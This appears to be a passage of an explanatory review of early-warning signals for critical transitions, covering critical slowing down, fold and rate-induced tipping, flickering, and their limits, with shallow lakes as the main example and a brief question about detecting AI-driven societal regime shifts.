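# Early-warning signals of critical transitions and whether they could detect AI-driven regime shifts

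## What a critical transition is and what an early-warning signal claims

An early-warning signal is a trend in a statistic, such as the variance of a series of measurements, that researchers read as evidence that a system is approaching an abrupt and lasting change. The idea comes from the mathematics of dynamical systems, and ecologists, climate scientists, physicians and economists have since tried it on their own data, with mixed results. It rests on the prediction that near certain thresholds a system takes longer and longer to recover from small shocks, and that this slowing alters its ordinary fluctuations before the abrupt change happens. Shallow lakes are the usual example, because some stay clear for years while pollution builds up and then quickly turn cloudy.

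### A lake with two states

Lake Veluwe, in the central Netherlands, is 1.5 metres deep on average and was formed in 1957, when engineers reclaimed land from the larger Lake IJsselmeer. At first the bottom was visible everywhere, even in summer, and meadows of stonewort, a submerged plant, covered much of it. Treatment plants and farm streams added phosphorus to the lake. By the early 1970s the stonewort had disappeared, and blooms of cyanobacteria lasted all year.

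Ibelings, Portielje and colleagues (2007) describe the lake's later recovery in *Resilience of Alternative Stable States during the Recovery of Shallow Lakes*. In 1979 water managers cut the phosphorus load from more than 3 grams per square metre a year to about 1, and began flushing the lake with cleaner water. Chlorophyll, the standard measure of the amount of plankton in water, soon fell from peaks above 200 micrograms per litre to around 50, but the water stayed turbid. It did not clear across the whole lake until 1996, after commercial fishing had reduced the stock of bream, a bottom-feeding fish, from about 120 to 40 kilograms per hectare.

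This history illustrates most of the subject's vocabulary. Water clarity is the state variable, the quantity an observer watches. Phosphorus is the control parameter, the outside condition whose change pushes the system towards or away from a shift. An equilibrium is a state the system would stay in if undisturbed, and it is stable if the system returns to it after a small push.

Feedbacks, processes whose effects act back on their causes, hold a lake at one equilibrium or another. *Alternative Attractors of Shallow Lakes* (Scheffer, 2001) describes how plants keep clear water clear by holding down the sediment, taking up nutrients and sheltering the zooplankton that graze on algae. In turbid water, too little light reaches the bottom for plants to grow. Waves and foraging fish then stir up the bare sediment, which makes the water darker, and the fish eat the zooplankton that would otherwise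 control the algae.

Such a lake may change little as phosphorus rises, until the phosphorus reaches a level at which plants begin to die and each loss causes more. That level is a tipping point, a threshold at which a small further change produces a large, self-reinforcing one. In Lake Veluwe, the plants disappeared at phosphorus concentrations above 0.20 milligrams per litre and returned only below 0.10, about half the level at which they had disappeared. Between those two levels, the lake could be clear or turbid, depending on its past. This property is called hysteresis, and it means that returning the cause to its level at the shift does not restore the old state.

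A single number for a tipping point is a simplification, though. *Regime shifts and transformations in social-ecological systems* (Rocha, Schill and colleagues, 2025) points out that the word "point" assumes one driver and one variable of interest, and that with several drivers the threshold becomes a line or a surface. Lake Veluwe had at least two drivers, since its full recovery depended on the bream as well as the phosphorus.

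The lake example is also disputed. Ibelings and colleagues themselves wrote that field data alone could not formally demonstrate cause and effect, and they had to estimate the plant cover of the 1960s from counts of the birds that ate the plants. *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns* (2023) presents a broader challenge, based on 2,986 summer averages from 902 shallow lakes in Denmark and the United States. Davidson, Sayer and colleagues simulated similar data for lakes with and without two alternative equilibria. With two equilibria, averaging over more years should separate the lakes into two clusters without making nutrients a better predictor of chlorophyll. The real lakes formed one cluster, and in the 99 lakes with five years of data, nutrients explained more than 80 per cent of the variation in chlorophyll.

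That is good evidence that plankton in shallow lakes do not generally have two equilibria. It is weaker evidence against two equilibria in Lake Veluwe, where chlorophyll did fall promptly with phosphorus but stirred-up sediment kept the water turbid. Chlorophyll there showed much less hysteresis than water clarity did, so whether a transition appears in the record at all can depend on which state variable is measured.

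### Regime shifts and critical transitions

A regime shift is a large, abrupt and lasting change in how a system behaves, whatever its cause. A critical transition is a regime shift that happens because the system's current equilibrium loses stability as a control parameter passes a threshold. This loss of stability is an example of a bifurcation, which is any change in the number or stability of a system's equilibria as a parameter varies.

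Researchers use these terms in different ways. Physicists reserve "critical" for transitions in which the system changes continuously, whereas ecologists usually mean a jump. *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (Krueger, Halder et al., 2026) reports that definitions of "tipping point" differ too, with one prominent definition allowing gradual change and another requiring a feedback, a threshold and persistence.

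The distinction matters because a system can shift without losing any stability. Krueger and colleagues follow Ashwin and colleagues in classifying shifts by cause, and we can picture these causes using a marble resting in a bowl.

- **Bifurcation.** The bowl slowly flattens until nothing holds the marble in place. Rising phosphorus does this to the clear state of a lake, if the standard account is right.
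- **Noise.** The bowl keeps its shape, but random jolts throw the marble over the rim. In noise-induced tipping the old equilibrium is still stable when the system leaves it.
- **Rate.** The bowl keeps its shape and nobody jolts it, but someone slides it sideways so fast that the marble cannot keep up. Had the bowl travelled the same distance slowly, the marble would have gone with it. In rate-induced tipping, likewise, conditions change too fast for the system to follow its equilibrium.

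*Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) adds a single overwhelming shock, such as an exceptionally large forest fire, as a separate cause. A large, permanent change in outside conditions can also shift a system that has no tipping point.

The marble rolls back more slowly after a nudge only when the bowl flattens. The standard signals therefore apply to bifurcations, and a shift that has another cause and comes without warning does not refute the theory behind them. This defence is fair, but proponents can use it to excuse any missed shift unless independent evidence shows what caused the shift.

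### From a record to a signal

The recovery rate is the speed at which a system returns to equilibrium after a small shock. Critical slowing down is the fall of that rate towards zero as the system approaches certain bifurcations. The direct test is to disturb the system slightly and time its return, but this is seldom practical for a large lake and not feasible for a national economy. Researchers can use natural disturbances instead, because weather and chance events constantly disturb almost every real system.

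If a system recovers slowly, today's value still reflects much of yesterday's shock, so the lag-1 autocorrelation (the correlation between each observation and the one before it) rises. The variance also rises, because shocks accumulate before they can fade. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) compares light harvesting of a model population with harvesting close to the tipping point. The correlation between successive states rose from 0.76 to 0.90, and the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) rose from 0.016 to 0.091.

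An analyst follows a fairly standard series of steps to get a signal from a real record, such as 400 weekly measurements of a lake's clarity.

1. The analyst fits a smooth curve to the record and subtracts it. What remains, the residuals, are the short-term ups and downs. Without this step a slow drift in the average would make neighbouring values resemble each other, and the drift could pass for slowing.
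2. The analyst lays a window over part of the residuals. Half the length of the record is a common starting point, so the window covers weeks 1 to 200, then weeks 2 to 201, and so on to the end. This gives 201 windows.
3. Within each window the analyst computes the autocorrelation and the variance. Each statistic now has its own series of 201 values, which should climb if the lake is slowing down.
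4. The analyst scores the climb with Kendall's tau, a number that runs from -1 for a series that only falls to 1 for a series that only rises.

Kendall's tau depends only on the order of the values. The analyst takes every possible pair of windows and asks whether the later one has the higher value (a concordant pair) or the lower one (a discordant pair). For *n* windows,

τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / (*n*(*n* − 1)/2).

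If five windows had autocorrelations of 0.50, 0.55, 0.53, 0.60 and 0.66, nine of the ten pairs would be concordant and one discordant, so tau would be 0.8. Ecologists like the measure because a few extreme values cannot dominate it and it doesn't require the trend to be a straight line.

A high tau is weaker evidence than it looks. Neighbouring windows in the example share 199 of their 200 observations, so the statistic changes smoothly and can drift upwards for a long time by chance. Ordinary significance tests assume independent values, so they overstate the evidence. A better test compares the observed tau with those from surrogate records, which are artificial series with the same autocorrelation as the original but no approaching transition.

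The results also depend on the window length and smoothing the analyst chooses. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes advise at least 30 to 50 observations per window because a short window gives erratic estimates, though a long one blurs recent change. The smoothing in the first step involves a similar compromise, since a curve that follows the data too closely removes the slow fluctuations the analyst is looking for. Careful analysts repeat the calculation with other settings and report whether the trend persists.

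Some early-warning signals don't depend on critical slowing down. A system with two alternative states may flicker, jumping back and forth between them under strong shocks before it settles in the new one. Flickering raises the variance of the state variable and gives its distribution two separate humps.

### From Wissel to Scheffer

Physicists knew about critical slowing down long before ecologists did, from work on magnets near the temperature at which they lose their magnetism. Krueger and colleagues recount that the term "tipping point" first described the share of black residents at which white residents began to leave American neighbourhoods. In ecology, Holling argued in 1973 that an ecosystem can have several equilibria, when most of his colleagues expected nature to return to a single one after a disturbance.

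In 1984, Wissel showed that the time a population needs to return to equilibrium grows in a characteristic way as it approaches a threshold, whatever the details of the system. He proposed that ecologists extrapolate from measured return times to find the threshold before the population reaches it. Preliminary experiments on harvested rotifers (microscopic aquatic animals) agreed well with the theory.

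Measuring return times requires disturbing the system, but the next indicators to be developed, autocorrelation and variance, can be measured without doing so. In 2004 Held and Kleinen found rising autocorrelation in a model of the Atlantic's overturning circulation as it neared a bifurcation, and in 2006 Carpenter and Brock found rising variance in a model of a lake. In 2009 Scheffer and colleagues brought such results together with examples from epilepsy, fisheries and finance. They argued that otherwise unrelated systems should show similar signs near a bifurcation, because the mathematics there hardly depends on what the system is made of.

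Although this thesis was ambitious, Scheffer and colleagues claimed only that the signals may help in judging whether a critical transition is becoming more likely where there is already reason to suspect one. They acknowledged that controlled experiments had so far demonstrated slowing at bifurcations only in lasers and nerve cells. They warned that the signals could miss transitions or give false positives, which are warnings that no transition follows. They also expected the moment of a transition to remain hard to predict, since a chance shock will often tip a system before it reaches the threshold.

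### Three questions about any signal

Later studies have often assumed the condition instead of checking it. In *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) separate three questions that such studies tend to treat as one.

**Dynamical plausibility** means that the system can undergo the kind of transition that produces the signal. For a lake, this depends on whether two equilibria exist, and Davidson and colleagues dispute that they do.

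**Detectability** is whether the available measurements would reveal the signal. The record has to be long enough, the observations have to be frequent enough to capture the system's recovery from disturbances, and the measured quantity has to track the one that matters. A lake's recovery might slow as predicted without the change showing up in samples taken twice a year.

A signal has **predictive utility** if it gives an observer specific information about what will happen, early enough to act on, that the system's current condition doesn't already show. A signal can lack predictive utility even when the answer to the other two questions is yes. In the beehives that Proverbio and colleagues studied, for instance, the indicators often rose in colonies that survived.

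A common error is to confuse the chance of seeing a signal before a transition with the chance of a transition after seeing a signal. Bayes' theorem relates them:

P(transition | signal) = P(signal | transition) × P(transition) / P(signal).

In a hypothetical group of 100 lakes, five are approaching a transition. The signal appears in four of those five and in 19 of the 95 healthy ones. It catches 80 per cent of the transitions, but only four of the 23 lakes that show it will shift, so a manager who acts on it will be right about 17 per cent of the time. Studies that examine only systems already known to have shifted cannot measure how often false alarms occur, because they include no healthy systems.

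People have begun to ask the same questions about societies because some researchers argue that artificial intelligence could cause a large, abrupt and lasting change in an economy, a state or another social system (an AI-driven regime shift). Krueger and colleagues describe one relevant mechanism, in which each person adopts a new technology only once enough others have, so adoption can stay low for a long time and then cascade. If employment in an occupation, for example, recovered more and more slowly from small shocks before such a change, a statistics office might notice in time for a government to respond.

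## Theory: why recovery slows before some tipping points

A statistics office could hope for such notice only if recovery slows before the change. For one class of transitions, a short argument shows that it must, under assumptions that real systems often violate. The argument uses little more than the slope of a curve at one point.

### From a small push to a recovery rate

Let *x* be the state variable, such as the density of plankton in a lake, and μ the control parameter. Suppose the rate at which *x* changes depends only on these two:

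dx/dt = f(x, μ).

At an equilibrium x\*, f is zero and *x* stays where it is. Now push the system a small distance *y* away. Close to the equilibrium the curve of f is almost a straight line, and using the line in place of the curve (linearising) gives

dy/dt = −k y,

where k is minus the slope of f at x\*. If k is positive, the displacement shrinks as exp(−kt), so k is the recovery rate. The recovery time, 1/k, is how long the displacement takes to fall to about 37 per cent of its starting size.

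In the picture of the marble in the bowl, k is the curvature at the bottom of the bowl, so it falls as the bowl flattens. *Prospects for Acoustically Monitoring Ecosystem Tipping Points* (Le Penru, Bury and colleagues, 2025) describes a landscape whose height at each point is V(x) = −∫ f dx. The bowl is a valley in this landscape, and the bottom of each valley is a stable equilibrium.

With a random term for the shocks, the equation becomes

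dy = −k y dt + σ dW.

Here dW is a stream of independent, normally distributed shocks, known as white noise, and σ is their strength. Both early-warning signals follow from this equation.

Between two observations a time Δt apart, a fraction exp(−kΔt) of the original displacement remains. The shocks that arrive in between are independent of that displacement, so they add no correlation. The lag-1 autocorrelation is therefore exp(−kΔt).

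The variance comes from a balance. Shocks add σ² to it in each unit of time, while recovery removes 2k times whatever variance there is. (The 2 appears because variance is a squared displacement, and squares shrink twice as fast.) The two flows cancel when

variance = σ²/(2k).

As k falls to zero, the autocorrelation rises to 1 and the variance grows without limit. Neither formula depends on what *x* measures, which explains the generality that Scheffer and colleagues claimed.

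### The fold bifurcation

So far nothing explains why k should fall. For that we need a particular bifurcation, and the usual choice for a lake that turns cloudy abruptly is the fold, in which a stable and an unstable equilibrium meet and disappear. Its simplest equation is

dx/dt = μ − x².

When μ is positive, there are two equilibria, at √μ and −√μ. The slope of the right-hand side is −2x. At √μ this gives a recovery rate of k = 2√μ, while at −√μ the slope is positive and any displacement grows. As μ falls, the two equilibria move closer together and meet at μ = 0. Below zero there is no equilibrium, and *x* decreases without bound. In this equation, μ is therefore the distance to the tipping point.

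The following values assume an observation every 0.5 time units.

| Distance left, μ | Recovery rate, k | Recovery time, 1/k | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.25σ² |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.5σ² |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 0.82 | 1.25σ² |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 5 | 0.90 | 2.5σ² |

As μ falls from 1 to 0.04, the recovery rate drops from 2 to 0.4, the autocorrelation rises from 0.37 to 0.82, and the variance becomes five times as large. Because the recovery rate is proportional to the square root of μ, much of this change happens close to the tipping point. At μ = 0.25, three quarters of the way there, the recovery rate has only halved.

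Suppose μ falls steadily by 0.01 per time unit and reaches the tipping point after 100 units. When the variance has grown fivefold, four units remain, which is less than two recovery times and far too short to estimate anything well. The formulas also assume that the system has time to settle into its typical fluctuations at each value of μ. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2026) states this condition as an ordering of timescales, in which the shocks must be much faster than the recovery, and the recovery much faster than the change in the control parameter. Under steady pressure, a system near a fold always breaks this ordering eventually, because the recovery time grows while the time left shrinks.

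The sampling interval also affects autocorrelation. With an observation every 5 time units instead of every 0.5, autocorrelation would rise only from nearly zero to 0.14 as μ fell from 1 to 0.04. The variance formula doesn't contain Δt, so sparse sampling doesn't change the expected variance.

Linearising also dropped the y² term from the full equation for a displacement y from the stable equilibrium, dy/dt = −2√μ y − y². That term makes recovery asymmetric. At μ = 0.04, a system displaced by 0.2 away from the unstable equilibrium begins to return at a speed of 0.12, while one displaced by 0.2 towards it begins to return at 0.04, a third of that speed. The system therefore spends longer on the side nearer the unstable equilibrium, and the distribution of *x* develops a tail there, which statisticians measure as skewness. *Early signatures of regime shifts in gene expression dynamics* (2012)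 gives the same explanation for a model of gene expression, in which fluctuations reach further towards the state that the system is about to enter.

The unstable equilibrium is the rim of the bowl. As μ falls from 1 to 0.04, the rim's horizontal distance from the bottom falls from 2 to 0.4, and the height a shock must overcome falls by a factor of 125. Random shocks therefore often tip a system before it reaches the bifurcation, so observers are unlikely to see the infinite variance that the formula gives there.

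Recovery also slows before transitions other than folds. Le Penru and colleagues contrast two versions of a harvested population. If the harvest levels off when animals are abundant, the population can collapse at a fold. If the harvest stays proportional to the number of animals, the population declines smoothly to extinction, a transition called a transcritical bifurcation. Recovery slows in both versions, so a manager cannot tell from the slowing whether to expect a jump.

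In some models, the signals change in the opposite direction. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes describe an ecological model in which changing conditions squeeze the bowl instead of flattening it. The sides get steeper, recovery speeds up, and variance and autocorrelation fall before the transition. An analyst who tests only for rising trends would miss the approaching transition.

### Why variance and autocorrelation should rise together

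The two formulas share the same k, which provides a check. Dividing the variance by the recovery time cancels k and leaves σ²/2. Ditlevsen and Johnsen (2010) point out in *Tipping points* that this ratio depends only on the strength of the shocks. If the shocks stay the same and the recovery time grows fivefold, the variance must too.

If the variance rises while the autocorrelation stays flat, the likely explanation is stronger shocks, with no loss of stability. If the autocorrelation rises while the variance stays flat, the shocks would have to be weakening exactly in step with the recovery rate, which Ditlevsen and Johnsen consider too much of a coincidence to assume. They conclude that a rise in one statistic without the other is not evidence of an approaching bifurcation, and they criticise earlier climate studies that relied on autocorrelation alone.

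For example, a rise in autocorrelation from 0.37 to 0.82, at Δt = 0.5, implies a fivefold fall in k. If the variance has grown tenfold over the same period, slowing accounts for a factor of five and stronger shocks, which have doubled σ², account for the remaining factor of two.

This rule is too strict for real records. A system that recovers slowly drifts in long swings, and a short window catches only part of a swing, so the measured variance can be too low just when the true variance is growing. A flat variance in a short record is therefore weak evidence against slowing. In Ditlevsen and Johnsen's simulations, with windows of 100 time units, chance variation obscured the trend in autocorrelation more than the trend in variance.

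The check also requires extreme shocks to be rare. *Early warning signs of critical transitions* (2023) treats heavy-tailed noise, in which they are common. The variance of a system with such noise does not converge to a finite value, so the sample variance can keep rising while k stays constant.

### Flickering

The theory above assumes weak noise, so the system stays close to one equilibrium. Under strong noise, a system can flicker between two stable states well before either disappears. Flickering raises the same statistics, but through jumps between the states rather than slower recovery.

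If a system spends a share p of its time in one state and the rest in another, and the states lie a distance D apart, the jumps between them add p(1 − p)D² to the variance. For example, a lake might have clear and turbid states 1 unit apart, with a variance of 0.01 within each. If it spends 5 per cent of its time turbid, the total variance is 0.0575, almost six times the variance within each state, although recovery within each state is as quick as before. The rare turbid periods also give the distribution a long tail on one side, which makes it skewed. As the lake approaches an equal split between the two states, the skewness fades while the variance keeps growing.

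The effect on autocorrelation depends on how often the lake is sampled. If the lake stays in each state for several observations, neighbouring values tend to come from the same state and autocorrelation rises. If observations are sparse, autocorrelation can fall.

In *Flickering as an early warning signal*, Dakos, van Nes and Scheffer (2013) compared slowing and flickering in a model of phosphorus in a lake. They ran the model 200 times with weak noise and 200 times with noise five times as strong, increasing the phosphorus input over 2,000 time steps in each run. They then computed standard deviation, autocorrelation and skewness in windows of 200 steps. With weak noise, all three rose before the transition.

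With strong noise, flickering began after about 800 steps. Before then, only the standard deviation had clearly risen. Autocorrelation and skewness rose sharply afterwards, too late to warn of the first crossing because the lake had already entered its turbid state. Even the early rise in standard deviation is weaker evidence than it looks, because part of it would have happened without any loss of stability. Dakos and colleagues made the shocks proportional to the phosphorus concentration, which was itself increasing.

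Dakos and colleagues also ran the model with a constant phosphorus input and noise that grew stronger. The indicators rose again, though no bifurcation was approaching. A rise in all of them therefore doesn't establish that recovery is slowing, and the researchers accept that slowing recovery and growing noise may be hard to tell apart in practice.

Flickering, unlike slowing, can give a glimpse of the other state. A system spends most of its time in the valleys of its landscape, so its past values can be used to draw a rough map of that landscape. The height at each value *x* is −log p(x), where p(x) is how often that value occurs. In the simulations with rising phosphorus and strong noise, this method located both states fairly accurately, but only once the lake was well inside the range where both existed. When noise alone drove the jumps, the map also showed valleys that the model did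 not have. Dakos and colleagues knew the correct answer beforehand, but researchers studying a real lake would not.

### Several variables, one slow direction

When several variables affect one another, as plankton, plants, fish and phosphorus do in a lake, a matrix called the Jacobian replaces the single slope. It lists how each variable's rate of change responds to a small change in each of the variables. In the simplest case, a displacement along one of the matrix's eigenvectors shrinks without changing direction, and each eigenvector has its own recovery rate.

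At a fold, the recovery rate falls to zero in only one direction. The bowl becomes a trough, flat along its length but still steep across. Recovery slows along the trough, so a variable that mostly records movement across it may show very little slowing.

Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, modeled a predator that eats only adult prey. They raised the predator's death rate in small steps until its population collapsed. At each step they simulated 60,000 time units and kept the last 50,000, so they had ample data. The predator's fluctuations did not grow before the collapse. Only the juvenile prey showed a warning, because the direction in which the system recovered most slowly lay almost entirely along the juvenile axis.

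Warning signals also depended on which populations the shocks hit. When Boerlijst and colleagues disturbed only the adult prey, or all three populations in unison, no variable showed a warning signal and all the autocorrelations fell. These shocks pushed the system across the trough, the direction in which recovery was becoming faster.

A later analysis of the same model, *Which System Variables Carry Robust Early Signs of Upcoming Phase Transition?*, disputes part of this. It reports warning signs in the predator as well as in the juveniles, and criticizes the earlier work for not doing a full eigenvalue analysis. The results may conflict less than they seem to if the slow direction has a small predator component. The predator would then have to show the slowing eventually, but the signal could stay too faint to notice until very near the collapse.

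Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen work out exactly this situation. They combine a slowing variable X, which approaches a fold, with a stable variable Y, which fluctuates in the same way throughout. The observer measures neither directly but a mixture,

Z = cos(θ) X + sin(θ) Y,

where θ is the angle between the measured direction and the slow one. In the notation of the fold above, with k = 2√μ, the variance of the mixture is

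variance of Z = A/√μ + B.

A depends on the angle and on the shocks to X, and B is the constant contribution of Y. Unless the angle is exactly 90 degrees, the variance still grows without limit as μ approaches zero, but the growth becomes visible late.

Suppose A is 1 and B is 9. As μ falls from 1 to 0.04, the slowing part of the variance grows fivefold, but the total variance of Z grows by only 40 per cent, from 10 to 14. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen illustrate detection with a rise of 50 per cent above the starting value. An observer of X alone would see that rise at μ = 0.44, with plenty of warning, while an observer of Z would not see it until μ = 0.028.

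The mixture also distorts estimates of how much time is left. An analyst who mistakes Z for the slowing variable would see a rise from 10 to 14 and infer that about half the distance remained, since (10/14)² is 0.51, when 4 per cent actually remains. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen show that, in their model, this error always makes the system look safer than it is.

Inertia and red noise can also make an approaching tipping point harder to detect. Inertia is the tendency of a moving quantity to keep moving. With inertia and heavy damping, the autocorrelation starts close to 1 and has little room to rise. An observer who recorded the speed of change instead of the quantity itself would find no growth in variance and no slowing, even at the fold. Red noise consists of shocks that persist from one moment to the next. Under red noise the variance climbs more steeply than under white noise, but each window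 holds less independent information, so the trend may still be harder to establish.

These results come from mathematics and simulation, and they assume a fold and a slowly changing control parameter. The calculation for Z also assumes that Y has a constant, finite variance and fluctuates independently of X. It shows that a fold can be near even when the record is flat, but not how often real variables are as poorly suited to detecting one as Z. The independence assumption may also be too optimistic. Morr, Boers and Ashwin (2023) show that noise in the other dimensions can interfere with variance and autocorrelation so that both fail to signal the bifurcation.

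One remedy is to measure several variables and look for the slow direction in the data. *Eigenvalues of the covariance matrix as early warning signals for critical transitions* proposes tracking the variance along the direction in which the variables jointly fluctuate most, along with its share of the total variance. This assumes that a change in a single quantity could cause the bifurcation, and that shocks along the slow direction don't weaken as fast as the recovery does. The method works best when the slow direction already has the most variance. If a stable variable has a variance of 9 and an independent, slowing variable starts with a variance of 1, the method tracks the stable variable's variance until μ falls to about 0.012.

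### Forecasting from variance alone

If the variance follows a known curve, an analyst might extend the curve to find the threshold. For a fold, the variance is proportional to 1/√μ, so 1/variance² falls in a straight line to zero at the tipping point. Two accurate measurements would be enough to draw the line.

How variance grows near the threshold depends on the type of bifurcation. Masuda (2026), in *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone*, notes that near a transcritical bifurcation, or a Hopf bifurcation (where steady behaviour gives way to oscillation), variance grows as one over the distance to the threshold, without the square root that applies near a fold. Suppose an analyst assumed this faster growth for a system that was actually approaching a fold, and measured the variance at μ = 1 and μ = 0.25. The analyst would place the threshold at μ = −0.5 when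 it is really at zero, so the system would tip earlier than forecast.

Masuda therefore lets the data choose the exponent. The method, called TIPMOC, fits

V(u) = a(u_c − u)^(−γ) + b,

where u is the control parameter, u_c the estimated threshold and γ the exponent, which should be 1/2 for a fold and 1 for the other types. The constant b could absorb a steady contribution like that of Y in the mixture above, though a short, noisy record may not pin it down. After each new measurement TIPMOC compares this curve with a straight line, using a score that penalises extra parameters. It declares an approaching bifurcation when the curve wins by a wide margin three times running.

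The comparison with a straight line addresses a weakness of Kendall's tau, which can be high even when no bifurcation is approaching. Masuda simulated a system that had no bifurcation but whose variance rose steadily because the noise grew stronger. Its average tau was 0.87, higher than in any of the simulated systems that were approaching a bifurcation. TIPMOC raised no false alarms in 100 runs of this system, or in 100 runs of a harvested population whose parameters ruled out a tipping point. However, the growing-noise test favoured TIPMOC because the variance rose in a straight line, which was the alternative that TIPMOC considers. Noise that strengthened at an accelerating rate would be harder to distinguish from an approaching bifurcation.

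In the simulations that did contain a bifurcation, TIPMOC detected between 93 and 100 per cent of them. It was less accurate at locating the threshold. In a system with two stable states and a threshold at 3.08, the estimates averaged 3.01, and 70 per cent fell within about 0.31 of the threshold. In a predator–prey model, only 21 per cent fell within the equivalent range. When Masuda combined red noise with unevenly spaced values of the control parameter, which the method wrongly treated as evenly spaced, it still detected 99 per cent of the bifurcations, but the estimated thresholds varied so widely that they were of little use. The runs that detected a bifurcation earliest also tended to place the threshold too close.

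TIPMOC needs a lot of data. Masuda used up to 50 values of the control parameter and took 100 samples at each, after the system had settled. Collecting 5,000 samples from a lake measured once a week would take 96 years. Overlapping windows would reduce the number of samples needed but make the variance less responsive to recent change. Masuda did not apply the method to any real record, on the grounds that experiments have so far produced little evidence of variance diverging near a tipping point.

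## Theory and simulation: how signals go missing or mislead

Most of the theory so far describes a system that loses stability slowly while weak shocks of constant strength disturb it. Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026) list the conditions behind the standard indicators in *From trends to optimized forecasts*. The system must pass slowly through a bifurcation, the noise must be simple and weak, and the data must be plentiful and frequent. The pressure on the system must keep moving in one direction, and the system must be close enough to the threshold for the simple equations to hold. Studies do not always state these conditions, and analysts often have no clear way to check them. When a condition is not met, a transition can occur without a signal, or the indicators can rise when no transition is approaching.

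### Shifts with no loss of stability

In noise-induced tipping, a run of shocks carries the system over the rim of a bowl that has not changed shape. The average wait for such an escape is roughly

T = C exp(ΔU/D).

Here ΔU is the height of the rim above the bottom of the bowl, D is half the squared strength of the shocks (σ²/2), and C depends on how sharply the landscape curves at the bottom and at the rim. Ritchie and Sieber (2015), in *Early-warning indicators for rate-induced tipping*, study a system in which ΔU is 4/3 and C is π. The average wait is about 1.9 million time units if D is 0.1 and about 2,500 if D is 0.2. Making the shocks 41 per cent stronger therefore shortens the wait almost 800-fold but leaves the recovery rate at 2.

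If D stays at 0.2, variance and autocorrelation show no trend before the final excursion, which lasts only a few time units. An observer who knew the landscape and the noise could still calculate the risk of escape, about one in 2,500 per time unit, but could not tell from the record when the escape would happen.

Rate-induced tipping also leaves the shape of the bowl alone. Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011), in *Tipping points in open systems*, demonstrate it with the equation

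dx/dt = (x + s)² − μ,

where s is an outside condition that grows at a steady rate r, and μ is now a fixed positive number. If s stopped at any value, the system would have a stable equilibrium at x = −s − √μ and an unstable one at x = −s + √μ. The recovery rate at the stable equilibrium is 2√μ, whatever the value of s. Raising s therefore slides the whole landscape sideways without flattening it.

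To see what the movement does, let y = x + s, which is the system's position relative to the moving landscape. Since s grows at rate r,

dy/dt = y² − (μ − r).

This is again a fold, with μ − r as the distance to the threshold. While r is below μ, the system settles at y = −√(μ − r), lagging behind its equilibrium on the side nearer the edge of the basin. Once r exceeds μ, the system has nowhere to settle and x grows without bound. With μ = 1 and r = 1.1, a system that starts at its equilibrium diverges in about nine time units, even though a stable equilibrium exists at every moment.

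Whether the standard signals fail here depends on how the pace of change, r, varies. The recovery rate around the trailing position is 2√(μ − r), which drops from 2 to 0.63 as r rises from 0 to 0.9. An analyst might therefore notice recovery slowing if r rises gradually, but if r jumps from 0 to 1.1, the record before the jump contains no warning.

Shocks lower the safe rate. Ashwin and colleagues show, for example, that a system already pushed towards the rim, to y = 0.5, runs away at any r above 0.75. The system's recovery rate matters too, because the system trails its moving equilibrium by roughly r divided by that rate. At the same r, a system that recovers half as fast trails about twice as far behind.

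A small difference in rate can determine whether a system keeps up with a moving equilibrium or tips. *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replots an example from Ashwin and colleagues in which the equilibrium for Earth's average temperature moves. The temperature keeps up with a rate parameter of 0.16 but tips at 0.18, and the critical value is about 0.175.

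Ritchie and Sieber added noise to the first of these models and moved s by three units along a smooth ramp, fastest at time zero. The ramp's speed briefly reached 2.8 times the highest steady rate the system could follow without tipping. Without noise, the system still did not tip, because the fast stretch was short. With noise so weak that it would almost never tip a stationary system, about 36 per cent of runs tipped.

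Autocorrelation had just begun to rise at time zero, and variance rose noticeably only afterwards. Escape was most likely later still, at about 1.5 time units, so Ritchie and Sieber concluded that the indicators can give some forewarning of rate-induced tipping. That conclusion is hard to apply to a real record, because they calculated the indicators from the full probability distribution, which is equivalent to observing unlimited copies of the system at once. The warning lasted about three recovery times, and an analyst with one copy would see only a few independent fluctuations in that time.

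Real systems can combine these mechanisms. Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping points in complex ecological systems*, point out that in an oscillating system the same disturbance may cause a shift at one point of the cycle but not at another. For fast-changing conditions, Du Plessis and colleagues suggest estimating how far the system is from the moving rim instead of how quickly it recovers. This requires a reliable model and some knowledge of how the pressure will develop, which the standard indicators were meant to do without.

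### Too few recoveries to measure

A system that responds slowly can pass through an ordinary fold without giving a usable signal. In *No warning for slow transitions*, van der Bolt, van Nes and Scheffer (2021) simulated an overharvested population approaching collapse and varied how quickly it responded to all influences, including the shocks. They ran each version 100 times and kept the last 2,500 observations before the shift. Each indicator rose significantly in roughly 90 per cent of runs for the fastest systems, but in only about 40 per cent for systems that responded at a fifth of that speed.

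Measuring how a system recovers requires data on many recoveries, and a slow system completes few of them. Thirty seconds of data are enough to measure a person's balance, because the body corrects its posture about three times a second, or some 90 times in all. Matching that for a part of the ocean that takes ten years to recover would require 900 years of data, however often it was sampled.

Increasing the pressure faster has a similar effect. When van der Bolt and colleagues raised the harvest over 4,000 time steps, every run gave a significant signal, but when they raised it over 500 steps, only 60 to 68 per cent did, depending on the indicator. Part of this drop came from having fewer observations, but the signals were still harder to detect when they held the number of observations constant. The percentages are a little uncertain because the significance threshold for each setting came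 from only one of the 100 runs.

An analyst can also track the wrong recovery rate. Du Plessis and colleagues describe systems in which recovery in the slowest direction barely changes, while recovery in another, initially faster direction slows rapidly and becomes the slowest. Extending the observed trend would then put the threshold much too far away. The same error occurs if the pressure on the system suddenly accelerates.

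### Rising indicators without slowing

Studies of share prices and of sea ice have produced false alarms, which in theory can have several causes. The simplest is stronger white noise, which Ditlevsen and Johnsen's check should catch because such noise raises variance but not autocorrelation.

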